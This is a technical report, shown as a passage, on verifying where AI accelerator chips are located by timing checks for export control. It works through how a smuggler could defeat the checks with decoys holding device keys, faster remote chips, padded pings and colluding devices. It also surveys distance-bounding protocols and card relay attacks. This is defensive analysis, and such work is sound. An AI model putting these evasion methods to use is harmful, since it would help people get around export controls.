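| Source of variation | Share of computing time | Extra time in 2.9 s | Fibre path it hides |
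|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-bound work, several models | under 0.05% | under 1.5 ms | under 150 km |
| One GPU, repeated matrix multiplication | 1–6.5% | 28–187 ms | 2,800–18,700 km |
| 304 A100s, matrix multiplication | under 5% | under 145 ms | under 14,500 km |
| GPUs of one model at Meta, matrix multiplication | 1.6–14% | 48–407 ms | 4,800–40,700 km |
| Eight L40s in one server | 7.7% | 223 ms | 22,300 km |
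| H100 at 450 W instead of 700 W | 12% | 350 ms | 35,000 km |

The most distant places on Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart. A straight fibre of that length adds 200 milliseconds, or 6.9 per cent of the computing time. If the verifier has to tolerate a 7 per cent difference between honest chips, a correct answer before the deadline therefore does not limit where on Earth the accelerator could be.

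By comparison, a few milliseconds of network jitter can hide only a few hundred kilometres of distance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the computation and grows with its length. If the challenge took 100 milliseconds instead of 2.9 seconds, a 5 per cent difference between chips would be 5 milliseconds, and jitter would matter about as much.

### A faster accelerator can cancel the relay delay

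So far the table only describes honest chips. The smuggler can choose which accelerator answers, and he will choose a fast one. If the computation takes an honest chip C milliseconds and the relay delay is R, the relay is no later than the honest chip when the remote accelerator is faster by a factor of

C / (C − R)

For Tokyo and Shanghai, with C at 2,900 milliseconds and R between 11.7 and 23 milliseconds, the remote accelerator needs to be only 0.4 to 0.8 per cent faster. An attacker could find one that fast by testing the chips he has. The fastest of the 128 L40s that Wawdhane and colleagues tested was 10.8 per cent faster than the average, which would save 283 milliseconds on a 2.9-second job.

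Good cooling and an idle chip also help. The H100s in Erlangen have a base frequency of 1.6 gigahertz and a boost frequency of 1.98, so a chip that holds the boost frequency does work limited by arithmetic up to 24 per cent faster than one that has dropped to the base. Overclocking, or running a chip above its rated frequency, could add to this where the firmware permits it. A smuggler can also use settings that would be uneconomical for an honest owner, because he needs them for only a few seconds at a time.

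A newer chip gives a much larger head start. In the cluster with 83,000 GB200s, each GB200 delivered 2.4 times the performance of an H100, even with its power limited. If the same ratio held for the challenge, the 2.9-second job would take 1.2 seconds, leaving 1.7 seconds for the relay. Shortening the challenge to 100 milliseconds would not solve this, because the newer chip would still save 58 milliseconds, far more than a relay between Tokyo and Shanghai needs.

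How much faster a newer chip is depends on the task. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compared Nvidia's B200 with the later B300 and found the B300 slower on several tasks, including a physics program using high-precision arithmetic that ran 16 times slower. A verifier could look for a task on which new chips have little advantage, but it would have to compare every model the smuggler might own, since a smuggler who finds the B300 too slow could use a B200 instead.

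The attacker can also divide the work among several chips. Large matrix multiplications split easily, and AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs with fast connections between them. A perfect split across eight GPUs would cut the computing time from 2.9 seconds to 0.36, and even a very inefficient one would save over a second. The verifier can prevent this by using a computation in which each step needs the result of the previous one, but that may leave much of the accelerator idle and so test less of its performance.

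These options make the head start more dangerous than the allowance. The verifier can measure how much honest chips vary and set the allowance to match, but it can only guess what hardware is at the other end of the relay. It also can't counter a faster remote chip by setting the deadline below 2.9 seconds, because it has to accept an honest H100 that takes that long.

### How many false alarms does a deadline cause?

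Suppose that the smuggler has no head start and that the verifier knows how long a particular chip normally takes. The timing then varies only randomly, from the network and the computation, with a combined standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. This is optimistic, since 5 milliseconds is only 0.17 per cent of 2.9 seconds. Suppose also that the variation is normally distributed, that errors are independent, and that a relay adds exactly 10 milliseconds.

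If the verifier sets the limit 15 milliseconds, or three standard deviations, above the honest mean, an honest reply has a 0.135 per cent chance of exceeding it. Relayed replies take 10 milliseconds longer on average, so the limit is only one standard deviation above their mean. The verifier therefore catches about 16 per cent of relayed replies and misses the rest.

With 100,000 chips and one check a day, an error rate of 0.135 per cent produces 135 false alarms daily. If 100 of those chips are really decoys with a relay, they cause another 16 alarms a day. About nine in ten alarms would then be false, so an investigator who visited a site after each alarm would mostly find honest owners.

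The verifier can reduce false alarms by waiting for a pattern of failures, as the later design document recommends. If it investigated only chips that failed at least three of 30 daily checks, the numbers above imply that it would investigate about one honest chip in 100,000 in a given month, and 88 per cent of the relays.

Averaging is more efficient still. Averaging *n* independent runs divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so 25 runs reduce it from 5 milliseconds to 1. The verifier can then set the limit at 5 milliseconds, halfway between the honest and relayed means and five standard deviations from each. Each kind of error would happen about once in 3.5 million checks. The 25 runs would occupy the chip for 73 seconds, less than a thousandth of a day.

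### What averaging cannot remove

These good results depend on independent errors. If part of the error is the same in every run, averaging leaves it in place. Say that 3 of the 5 milliseconds come from something that persists throughout the check, such as the temperature of the room, and that the rest is independent with a standard deviation of 4. (Independent errors combine by their squares, and 3² + 4² = 5².) The standard deviation after 25 runs is then

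√(3² + 4²/25) ≈ 3.1 milliseconds

instead of 1. With the limit again at three standard deviations, the verifier would catch 59 per cent of the relays rather than practically all of them. More runs would hardly help, because the result can't fall below 3.

A constant speed difference between chips causes a larger error of the same kind. If a chip is 1 per cent slower than the verifier assumes, every reply arrives 29 milliseconds late, and averaging more replies does not reduce the delay. A chip that is 1 per cent faster can make up for a 29-millisecond relay delay on every reply, which hides the relay.

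One remedy is to compare each chip with its own record, which the manufacturer or someone else the verifier trusts would have to make before sale. If the verifier instead took the first measurement at the declared site, the record would include the relay delay if a smuggler had already installed a decoy. Even a factory record goes out of date when the owner changes the cooling or lowers the power limit. The record also describes only the registered chip, and a different chip may be answering the test.

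A verifier should also not assume that delays follow a normal distribution. Real delays often have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of replies at least *k* standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + *k*²), whatever the shape of the distribution. For *k* = 3 this is 10 per cent, or up to 10,000 false alarms a day instead of the 135 expected under a normal distribution. The real rate would probably be much lower, but a verifier can only find out by collecting enough honest replies to see the rare late ones. Monfared and colleagues leave this step to future work and give no rates of false alarms or missed detections for their timed challenges.

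### Do retries help the honest chip or the relay?

A verifier can reduce false alarms by letting a chip try again. If the limit stays at 15 milliseconds and a chip passes when any of three attempts succeeds, an honest chip almost never fails. But the verifier then catches only 0.4 per cent of relays, because a relay fails only if it is late three times in a row.

The verifier can instead use the retries to lower the limit. With three attempts, it can set the limit at 6.1 milliseconds above the mean and still fail only 0.135 per cent of honest chips. It then catches 48 per cent of relays, three times as many as with a single attempt. Averaging the three runs would catch 68 per cent if the errors are normally distributed. If the distribution has heavy tails, retries have an advantage, because one very late reply can raise the average enough to fail an honest chip, whereas a chip with retries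 can still pass on another attempt.

Retries also help only if the cause of the delay has gone by the next attempt. *A Large-Scale IPv6-Based Measurement of the Starlink Network* (2024) shows that delays on some satellite connections jump to a higher level and stay there for about 15 seconds, or a multiple of that. Three pings sent within a second during such a period would all be late. Few data centres connect through Starlink, but a congested fibre link can also stay congested for a while. Quick retries would have been worse on the overheated servers at EPFL, because each one would have made the next slower. A verifier should therefore spread its attempts over minutes or hours, which fits the advice to look for patterns over days.

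### Taking the fastest ping

For the ordinary ping, the later design document uses the shortest of about 20 RTTs, which is a better measure than the average. If only one ping in five avoids congestion, the chance that all 20 are delayed by it is about 1 per cent.

Taking the minimum does not help an attacker hide a relay. It removes jitter from the relay leg too, but the signal still has to cover the distance, which adds the same delay every time. Retries are harmless for an ordinary ping for the same reason. If the verifier converts time into distance at the speed of light in a vacuum, one fast reply is enough to show that the responder is within the calculated distance, no matter how many slow replies came before it.

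The fastest run is less informative for a performance challenge because the verifier knows the speed of light but not the shortest possible computing time. A run may be fast because the chip was cool or because a better chip did the work.

Some methods base the limit on past measurements instead of the speed of light. In the later design document, the maximum distance for each delay comes from a curve that lies above about 95 per cent of the distances observed between landmarks. This gives a smaller region than the speed of light does, but in about one case in 20 the true distance exceeds the maximum. A smuggler could deliberately create such a case by using an unusually direct line.

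### Subtracting the ping from the challenge time

A verifier can also use pings to remove the network delay from the challenge's response time. It sends signed pings shortly before and after the challenge and subtracts the shortest RTT from the response time. This leaves the computing time plus some jitter for an honest chip, and the remote accelerator's computing time plus the relay delay for a relay. A slow route delays the pings and the challenge equally, so it no longer causes an honest chip to fail.

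Monfared and colleagues subtract a fixed latency offset. Subtracting the time of a fresh ping instead would account better for changes in the route, but the decoy answers pings itself and can delay its replies. If it delays every ping by as much as the relay delays the challenge, the subtraction removes the relay delay and the computing time looks like that of an honest chip.

This padding enlarges the region in which the chip could be. Suppose the decoy in Tokyo has to hide 11.7 milliseconds, the least that a relay to Shanghai can add. The ping from Osaka then takes 21 milliseconds instead of 9.33, and the chip's maximum distance from Osaka rises from 933 kilometres to 2,100. Shanghai is about 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, so the verifier can no longer rule it out.

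This holds for any number of landmarks. If the decoy adds *p* milliseconds to every ping, the radius of each landmark's circle grows by 100*p* kilometres. The declared site was inside every original circle, so any place within 100*p* kilometres of it must be inside every enlarged circle. This follows because the direct distance from a landmark to that place can't be longer than the distance by way of the site. To hide the relay, *p* has to be at least the relay delay, which is at least L/100 milliseconds over L kilometres of glass fibre. The enlarged region therefore always includes the remote accelerator. If the relay might use radio or hollow-core fibre, the verifier has to use 150 kilometres per millisecond instead of 100, and the same argument applies.

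So padding cannot make a distant accelerator look honest to a verifier who checks the pings as well as the difference, provided the remote accelerator is no faster than the registered chip. If it is fast enough to make up for the relay delay, the decoy can answer the pings at once, without padding.

### How visible is added delay?

*Dude, where's that IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010) tested how well an adversary can deceive a location system by adding delay. It used measurements from 50 computers on PlanetLab, a research network. Each computer in turn was the target, and the other 49 served as landmarks. The paper simulated moving each target to 50 false locations, for 2,500 attempts in all. The adversary could delay a reply to any landmark but not speed one up, so the region of possible locations always grew, often by orders of magnitude.

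A simple defence is to reject any result whose region is too large. With a cut-off of one million square kilometres, the adversary escaped detection in 36 per cent of all attempts, and in 74 per cent of moves shorter than 1,000 kilometres. An adversary who knew exactly how the landmarks converted delay into distance could place the target more accurately, but had to add more delay to do so, and the cut-off rejected 83 per cent of those results.

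These percentages do not carry over directly to a relay. The adversary in the experiment wanted the target to appear in a different place, which requires a different delay for each landmark. A decoy is already in the right place and can delay every ping equally. The cut-off still limits how long that delay can be. A circle of one million square kilometres has a radius of 564 kilometres, so adding more than 5.6 milliseconds would take the region over the cut-off. Hiding the relay to Shanghai would produce a region of at least 4.3 million square kilometres, but a relay over a few hundred kilometres could stay below the cut-off, as the short moves did.

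Gill and colleagues also considered a proxy much like a decoy, which sits at the false location, answers all location tests and forwards everything else. They excluded it by assuming that the measurements reach the real target, and suggested putting a secret key inside the target to ensure this. Their assumed adversary was a cloud company that wanted to avoid keeping a copy of the customer's system at the promised location. A smuggler who has extracted the device key needs only a cheap device at the declared site.

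IAPS recommends a hard limit on reply time to guard against added delay. If a reply takes longer, the verifier treats the location as unconfirmed, whatever the reason. But IAPS estimates from trials with real ping times that honest chips might fail more than half the time under the vacuum limit. It suggests calibrating each landmark's delays to reduce these failures, but has not worked out how.

The estimate is rough and depends heavily on where the landmarks are. Under the vacuum limit, pinging a chip in Tokyo from Osaka barely fails to rule out Shanghai, while pinging it from a landmark in Tokyo would rule Shanghai out with hundreds of kilometres to spare. Suppose the Tokyo landmark is 50 kilometres of fibre from the chip and accepts pings of up to 2 milliseconds. The true round trip takes 0.5 milliseconds, so a decoy can add at most 1.5 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay to an accelerator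 up to 225 kilometres away at vacuum speed.

A nearby landmark helps only if the traffic also stays nearby. RIPE Atlas data show that Central Asian countries often depend on networks outside the region to reach one another. An honest chip in Kazakhstan could therefore miss a strict deadline timed from a landmark in Uzbekistan. The verifier would need a landmark in Kazakhstan with a direct connection to the chip's network provider.

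## Can distance-bounding protocols rule out a relay?

A signed ping uses one message both to prove identity and to measure time. Distance-bounding protocols separate these jobs so that the timed part can be as quick and predictable as possible. Cryptographers have designed them since the early 1990s, mostly for smart cards and electronic keys. They can rule out a relay that has to forward the timed messages to the device holding the secret key, but not one in which a decoy holds that key and forwards only the computation.

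### A commitment, some quick bits and a signature

*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) described the first protocol of this kind. Its purpose was to let a customer's smart card check that it was dealing with the cash machine in front of the customer. Cryptographers call the party whose distance is being checked the prover, which in a location test is the chip.

1. The prover picks *n* random bits, M₁ to Mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them, such as a hash. The commitment hides the bits but stops the prover from changing them later.
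2. The verifier sends one random challenge bit, Cᵢ, and starts its clock.
3. The prover immediately replies with the exclusive-or of Cᵢ and Mᵢ, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier stops its clock.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have used all *n* bits.
5. The prover reveals its random bits and signs the record of challenges and replies.
6. The verifier checks the commitment, the replies, the signature and the times.

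A distant prover might try to reply before the challenge arrives. But the correct reply depends on a bit it has not yet seen, so it has to guess, with a one-half chance of being right. The commitment stops it from changing Mᵢ afterwards to make a wrong reply correct.

An outsider near the verifier might instead try to exploit a distant honest prover by sending it guessed challenges in advance and learning its random bits from the replies. But the prover will then sign a record of those guesses, and the signature will fail verification unless every guess matches the verifier's actual challenge. In both cases the chance of success over n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

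### Two registers and no signature

*An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) describes a simpler version for contactless tokens, which have little computing power and draw electricity from the reader's radio field. The prover and the verifier share a secret key. The verifier sends a nonce, and both sides feed it and the key into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. They split the output into two registers of *n* bits each.

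The verifier then sends *n* random challenge bits, one at a time. If the challenge is 0, the prover replies with the next bit of the first register, and if it is 1, with the next bit of the second. The prover discards the unused bit from the other register. For example, if the registers begin 1001 and 0111 and the verifier sends 0, 1, 0, 0, the correct replies are 1, 1, 0, 1. The prover does not sign anything afterwards, because only a holder of the key could have filled the registers.

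Leaving out the signature makes guessing easier. An outsider can again question the distant prover early, using a guessed challenge. Half the time the guess is right and he has the correct reply. Otherwise he has a bit from the wrong register and must guess the reply, which succeeds half the time. His chance in each round is therefore

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

and over *n* rounds it is (3/4)ⁿ. A dishonest prover that replies early has about the same odds. It knows both registers, and in roughly half the positions they contain the same bit, so it can reply there without waiting for the challenge. Over 20 rounds, (3/4)ⁿ is one in 315. The verifier needs about 48 rounds to bring it down to one in a million.

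Hancke and Kuhn also considered an attacker who overclocks the token. The token gets its clock signal from the reader, so a false reader could speed it up enough to fit in two runs of the exchange with the same nonce. The attacker would send the opposite challenges in the second run and so learn the contents of both registers. Hancke and Kuhn proposed adding a filter that detects a doubled clock speed, or having the token contribute a nonce of its own.

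### Why the timed step must contain almost no computation

The verifier converts the measured time into a distance with the formula

distance ≤ *c* × (measured time − processing time) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, 30 centimetres per nanosecond. If the verifier subtracts one nanosecond too much for processing, the prover can be 15 centimetres further away than the result suggests. This is the earlier rule of 150 kilometres per millisecond on a smaller scale.

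For a door lock, even the time it takes to read a radio signal matters. In *Realization of RF Distance Bounding*, Rasmussen and Čapkun say that converting a signal to digital form, interpreting it and producing a reply takes about 170 nanoseconds, equivalent to 25 metres of distance. They built a prover that avoids most of this work by responding before it reads the challenge. It reflects the incoming signal on one of two radio channels, and its choice conveys the prover's own secret bit. This takes less than a nanosecond, so a cheating prover with infinitely fast hardware could appear at most 15 centimetres closer than it was.

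Cryptographic calculations are far too slow for the timed step. The token Hancke and Kuhn had in mind needs several milliseconds to compute its pseudorandom function, and in five milliseconds light could travel 750 kilometres and back. The token therefore fills its registers before the verifier starts timing.

Clulow, Hancke and colleagues point out in *So Near and Yet So Far* that a dishonest prover can gain time by using faster hardware if it has to compute a signature while the clock is running. The performance challenge has the same weakness on a much larger scale, because its computation can take seconds.

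The same computation cannot serve as both the timed step in distance bounding and a performance challenge. The timed step must be so simple that better hardware hardly speeds it up, while the challenge must be so demanding that ordinary hardware cannot finish it in time.

### Would the quick bits improve an internet ping?

A landmark that pings a chip over the internet doesn't need nanosecond precision, and sending single bits back and forth would be wasteful. The landmark could instead send 256 challenge bits in one packet and receive 256 reply bits in another.

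Clulow and colleagues describe this kind of shortcut in wireless networks. A prover can guess the last challenge bit and start replying before it arrives, which gains up to two bit periods with a one-half chance of success. It can also start sending the header of its reply while the end of the challenge is still arriving. But on a gigabit line a whole message takes 0.8 microseconds, and saving all of that would change the measured distance by only 120 metres, which is irrelevant to a verifier trying to tell Tokyo from Shanghai.

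The main benefit would be removing the signature from the timed step. If signing takes a millisecond, this would reduce the calculated maximum distance by up to 150 kilometres. But it also creates a new weakness to one of the four standard kinds of cheating.

### Four kinds of cheating

The names in the table are historical. Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues added the last one in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* and showed how the four attacks differ in which parties are honest.

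| Kind of cheating | Prover | Others involved | What it would mean for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia fraud | honest | an outside attacker | An outsider makes a distant chip seem near without its owner's help |
| Distance fraud | dishonest | nobody | A distant chip replies before the challenge arrives |
| Terrorist fraud | dishonest | a willing accomplice near the verifier | A distant chip supplies a nearby device with what it needs to reply |
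| Distance hijacking | dishonest | an honest prover that does not know of the fraud | A distant chip takes credit for the replies of a chip at the site |

Terrorist fraud can work even if the device key never leaves the chip. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the chip fills the registers in advance and takes its timed replies from them. If the owner can read the registers, he can send their contents to a device at the declared site, and that device will answer every challenge on time. This is a concern for AI chips because on most current systems the server's CPU has to run the verification protocol for the GPU. A plain signed ping does not have this weakness, since the chip can only sign the nonce after the clock has started. A verifier who switched to distance bounding would need the registers to stay inside the chip's protected hardware.

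Distance hijacking could let one chip stand in for several. Suppose an owner declares eight chips at a site, leaves one there and moves the other seven abroad. The verifier tests one of the missing chips with Brands and Chaum's protocol. The remaining chip answers the rapid bit challenges. The owner then suppresses its final signature and has the missing chip sign the same record instead. Because the signature is not timed, the verifier attributes the replies to the missing chip. The attack requires the missing chip to sign a record of an exchange it took no part in, which properly designed firmware would prevent.

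Of the 19 protocols that Cremers and colleagues examined, 10 were vulnerable to hijacking. Encrypting everything except the timed bits does not prevent this, because the dishonest prover can pose as a verifier to the honest prover and obtain its commitment. Tying the prover's identity to the timed replies prevents hijacking. For example, the prover can include its identity in the commitment, so that nobody else can claim the random bits while they are still secret.

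### A decoy can pass without breaking the protocol

A decoy with the device key does not fit any row of the table. Cremers and colleagues count a distance bound as correct if the prover "or his identifying key" is within the stated distance. The decoy has the key and is at the declared site, so the verifier's distance bound counts as correct.

Their formal model also treats dishonest parties as interchangeable, because they can share keys. A claim about a dishonest prover's distance therefore holds in the model if any dishonest party is close enough. A protocol could have a computer-checked proof of security that remained valid while the real accelerator was on another continent, because the proof covers the location of a party that could hold the key, not the location of the chip.

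Terrorist fraud is the attack most like this relay, since a distant prover works with a nearby accomplice. The usual defences prevent the prover from helping its accomplice without revealing its long-term key. They assume the prover won't reveal the key, just as someone who lends out a building pass normally doesn't want the borrower to be able to use it again.

A smuggler has no such reluctance, because he owns both the chip and the decoy. The defence might even help him if he could read the chip's registers but had not extracted its key, because the two registers together would reveal the key.

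The designers of these protocols acknowledged this limit. Hancke and Kuhn assume that the prover does not collude with anyone closer to the verifier, and Clulow and colleagues exclude such collusion because a dishonest prover "can obviously always release all its secret keys". This exclusion is often reasonable for a card or a door key, since the keyholder is the person who is supposed to be let in, but in export control the chip's owner is the main suspect.

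### Can the verifier run both tests side by side?

An obvious fix is to use distance bounding to locate the device key and a performance challenge to test for an accelerator, since neither test does both. The key can sign both results.

The decoy still passes when a distance-bounding protocol is combined with a performance challenge, just as it does when the challenge is combined with a signed ping. It answers the protocol's rapid bit exchange itself and forwards the computation to the distant accelerator, so the two results can come from devices in different places.

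The verifier could try to link the tests more closely, so that one device has to pass both. The accelerator can do its work before, during or after the quick exchange.

If the accelerator does the work before the timed exchange, the verifier might require the prover to fill its registers using the accelerator's answer. But the answer is only data, so the decoy can get it from the remote accelerator, fill the registers and reply on time. Once the decoy has the answer, its distance from the accelerator no longer matters.

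If the computation comes after the timed bit exchange, it might start from the bits just exchanged. But the decoy can forward those bits to the distant accelerator, so the test is again an ordinary performance challenge.

If the accelerator does the work between a timed challenge and its reply, as in Tee and Happel's scheme, the measured time depends on both the accelerator's distance and its speed, which may be uncertain. Splitting the work into many short rounds would at least add the relay's travel delay to every round.

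Cremers and colleagues found that a distance-bounding protocol that resists hijacking on its own, such as Hancke and Kuhn's, may become vulnerable when a different one runs in the same environment. A dishonest prover can then pass one protocol by using an honest prover's replies in the other.

### Binding the records does not bind the devices

Alpay and Alpay show how easily two sound measurements can appear to describe one machine. On rented GPUs, they run a program that measures how quickly each part of the chip reaches different regions of its memory, and use the resulting map of delays as a hardware fingerprint. They also measure the network delay to the host computer and put hashes of both sets of results in one certificate.

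In a test of an Nvidia B200, 169 measuring devices around the world timed connections to an open port on the host. With one impossible result discarded, the remaining results placed the host within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

The GPU took no part in those network measurements. A hash shows that nobody has altered the records since, but not that the computer answering on the port contains the GPU that produced the map. A computer at the claimed site could answer the network probes and forward the GPU program to a chip elsewhere. It would have plenty of time to do this, because one full map of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds.

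Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint solves the relay problem, because a substitute GPU would produce a different map. This works against a relay to a substitute, but in the attack considered here, the registered GPU does the work itself, so its map is correct. To detect the relay, the verifier would have to time the fingerprint measurement precisely enough to notice the delay from the extra distance.

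### What colluding devices can do

All these protocols depend on a key. In *Position Based Cryptography*, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) asked whether a verifier could instead use a device's position as its only credential. A military headquarters could then send a message that only someone at a particular base could read, even if an enemy had stolen every key there. Chandran and colleagues proved that no protocol can check a position securely under standard assumptions.

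The proof gives an explicit attack. Suppose that one verifier is 600 kilometres west of an empty site, another is 600 kilometres east of it, and signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The adversary places a device 150 kilometres from the site on each side, along the line between the verifiers.

| Time | Honest device at the site | Two colluding devices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Both verifiers send a message | Both verifiers send a message |
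| 1.5 ms | | Each device receives the message from its own side and forwards it to the other |
| 2 ms | Receives both messages and replies | |
| 2.5 ms | | Each device has both messages and replies to the verifier on its own side |
| 4 ms | Both verifiers receive the reply | Both verifiers receive the reply |

Each colluding device has all the information half a millisecond later than an honest device at the site would, but it is also half a millisecond closer to its verifier, so its reply arrives exactly on time. The same method works in three dimensions and for protocols with many messages. The adversary needs at most one device for each verifier, placed on a sphere around the site that contains no verifiers.

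The result assumes that the colluding devices can communicate secretly at the speed of light, that each can do everything the honest device can, and that computation takes no time. It holds even if the verifiers have unlimited computing power. It also holds if the adversary cannot break any ciphers, because the attack only runs copies of the honest device in other places.

If a smuggler can copy a device key into several decoys, pings from several landmarks can't prove that any of the decoys is at the declared site. In practice he would have to intercept messages addressed to the site, which is harder on the internet than with radio, where the signals reach the colluding devices anyway. A smuggler who can put one decoy at the site doesn't need to use several decoys or intercept messages.

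### Exceptions that still let the decoy through

Chandran and colleagues avoid their own result by assuming a limit on how much data the adversary can store or retrieve. In the simplest version, one verifier broadcasts a very long random string from the west and another sends a short key from the east, timed to reach the site together. The key determines how to calculate the answer from the string, which a device at the site can do as the string arrives. A device to the west receives the string before the key and can't store enough of the string to calculate the answer later.

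This assumption suits a burst of radio noise better than an internet connection. A 100-gigabit-per-second line delivers 750 gigabytes in a minute, which a data centre can easily store. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues (2017), in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity*, note that the proof also assumes that adversaries do not compute joint functions of the data they receive, and that removing this restriction would settle a long-standing open problem in the theory of communication.

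Quantum physics offers another exception, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and send it in two directions. *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification* (Liu, Liu and Qian, 2021) showed that the verifiers can be ordinary computers if the prover has a quantum one. In the protocol from *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026), the prover stores a quantum bit until one of the verifiers asks for it at a random moment. Colluding devices have to be ready at every possible moment, which uses up the entangled particles they need for the attack.

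Even if AI chips could run these protocols, the protocols would not expose a decoy at the declared site, because they prove only that some capable device is there. To pass, the decoy would need a large receiver or some quantum hardware, but not an accelerator.

Chandran and colleagues mention another solution, which does address the device's identity. The verifiers could give every prover tamper-proof, unclonable hardware that contains a secret. A device key is supposed to provide this. If it works, no decoy can exist, and an ordinary signed ping is enough to locate the chip.

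### Is a scarce accelerator another exception?

The attack in Chandran and colleagues' proof runs a complete copy of the honest device at each of several places. If the honest device has to do an accelerator's work, each copy needs its own accelerator, and a smuggler can't copy an H100 as easily as he can copy a key he already has. This is an inference from the proof, since Chandran and colleagues don't discuss scarce computing power.

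Suppose the smuggler has only one accelerator, it is no faster than the registered chip, and every honest chip takes exactly the same known time. The two verifiers, one west of the site and one east, send parts of a challenge that meet at the site, and the computation needs both parts. If the accelerator is 1,500 kilometres east of the site, the western part reaches it 5 milliseconds after passing the site, and the answer takes another 5 milliseconds to get back to the site. The western verifier therefore receives the answer 10 milliseconds after the deadline. Decoys don't help because they can't do the computation or shorten the journey. The same argument applies in three dimensions with four verifiers surrounding the site, because any other place is further from at least one of them.

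Under these conditions, timing would locate the accelerator. In this sense its scarcity is an exception like limited storage, but a much weaker one.

The exception disappears if the smuggler has accelerators on different sides of the site, because each can then run a full copy of the honest device. Smugglers usually deal in more than one chip, but a nearby landmark still limits where the chips can be. If the landmark is 50 kilometres from the site and the deadline has no slack, at least one accelerator must be within 50 kilometres of the landmark, however many others there are.

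The requirement of a known computing time is harder to meet. The storage limit keeps a distant device from getting the data it needs, but a distant accelerator needs only a nonce, so its only disadvantage is the travel time. If the verifier has to allow 1 per cent of a 2.9-second computation for differences in speed, a single accelerator can be as far as 4,350 kilometres away and still answer in time. Behera and Goyal state the same rule for position verification in general. The precision with which a protocol can locate anything depends on the difference between the time the verifier allows for an operation and the time an adversary needs. Their prover only has to store a quantum bit and send it back, which keeps that difference small. A performance challenge cannot be that simple, because it has to be too much work for a decoy.

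## What happened when relays were tried against timing checks on other devices?

The proofs behind distance bounding assume that the verifier knows how long an honest reply takes. Payment cards are a good test of that assumption, because researchers have relayed real payments and measured how much honest cards' reply times vary. Researchers have published fewer measurements for security chips and GPUs, but some of the checks on those devices are closer to a performance challenge, because the relay lets a slow device use a faster one.

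### Paying with a card that is somewhere else

In *Keep your enemies close*, Drimer and Murdoch (2007) relayed payments through the UK's Chip and PIN system. In their scenario, a customer at a restaurant puts her card into a fake terminal, expecting to pay for lunch. Meanwhile, an accomplice puts a fake card into a genuine terminal at a jeweller's. The fake terminal and card pass messages between the customer's card and the jeweller's terminal, so the customer pays for the accomplice's diamond. The thieves don't need the card's key or a flaw in its cryptography.

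Drimer and Murdoch's relay worked on two card readers and, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder, on a live shop terminal. One of the readers, a handheld device for online banking, still completed its transactions when they added three seconds to the delay, long enough for a radio signal to travel 450,000 kilometres, farther than the Moon, and back. They think vulnerable systems stay in use partly because designers believe relays are too difficult and expensive for criminals.

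Setting a stricter time limit helps less than expected. Most of a terminal's messages are predictable, so an attacker can get the card's answers early and store them. Only a reply that depends on a fresh nonce is evidence of distance, and the card takes time to compute that reply. Drimer and Murdoch give the example of a 100-millisecond calculation, where an attacker who runs the card's clock 1 per cent faster saves a millisecond, which they equate to 300 kilometres of signal travel. That is the round trip, so the card could be 150 kilometres away. Saving 1 per cent of a 2.9-second performance challenge would gain the attacker 29 times as much time.

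Drimer and Murdoch's own defence removed the computation from the timed step. They built Hancke and Kuhn's protocol for a wired card reader, with a clock that ticked every five nanoseconds. An attacker who used every trick Drimer and Murdoch could think of, and sent signals at the speed of light, would have had to be within about six metres. The prototype had both sides on a single chip, joined by up to two metres of cable, so this is close to the best that timing can do. They also assumed that extracting the card's key would cost a thief more than the fraud would bring in.

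The UK payment association said in 2007 that it knew of no relay attacks by criminals against Chip and PIN. Drimer and Murdoch attributed this to criminals having easier methods. Chip smugglers similarly have little reason to use relays as long as nobody times their chips.

Some contactless cards now have a timed check. Kuhn's slides *Distance-bounding protocols* describe one with a stated gap of 1.7 milliseconds between challenge and reply, though the card needs only 1.6. Kuhn puts the slack at 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds, and even 0.1 is enough for the card to be 15 kilometres away when it should be touching the reader. When Kuhn timed the exchange in software on an ordinary computer, it appeared to take over 14 milliseconds, so he recommends that the reader's own hardware record the times. A landmark could likewise record times in its network card, so that delays in its own software don't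 affect the measurement.

### How far apart are an honest card and a relayed one?

A contactless card can pay from a pocket without its owner noticing, whereas a Chip and PIN card goes into a slot. Chothia, Garcia and colleagues (2015) set out to protect contactless cards in *Relay Cost Bounding for Contactless EMV Payments*. They had relayed payments from cards in New York and Puerto Rico to a terminal in Birmingham, England, more than 5,000 kilometres away. Timing the existing messages would not have reliably stopped this, because either the card's computation took so long that the relay delay was small by comparison, or the attacker could fetch the message in advance.

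They proposed a small change to the protocol, in which the terminal times a message that takes a predictable time and that the attacker cannot fetch in advance. They used the term "cost bounding" because the change aims only to stop relays built from cheap, widely available equipment, such as the mobile phones a pickpocket would use. An attacker with specialised radio hardware might still succeed.

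Mastercard put a similar method into its specifications in 2016. The reader sends a random number and times the card's reply, which contains another random number and the card's estimates of how long it needs to respond. The card later signs these estimates, so an attacker cannot change them. If the reply is late, the reader tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

Two evaluations of this method reached different conclusions. Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues (2020), in *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, analysed its timing and found it secure. Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV relay protection*, point out that the earlier analysis did not vary the card's position. Customers hold their cards at different angles and distances, so Radu and colleagues put a test card in 30 positions, between 5 and 31 millimetres from the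 reader, and measured its timing 20 times in each.

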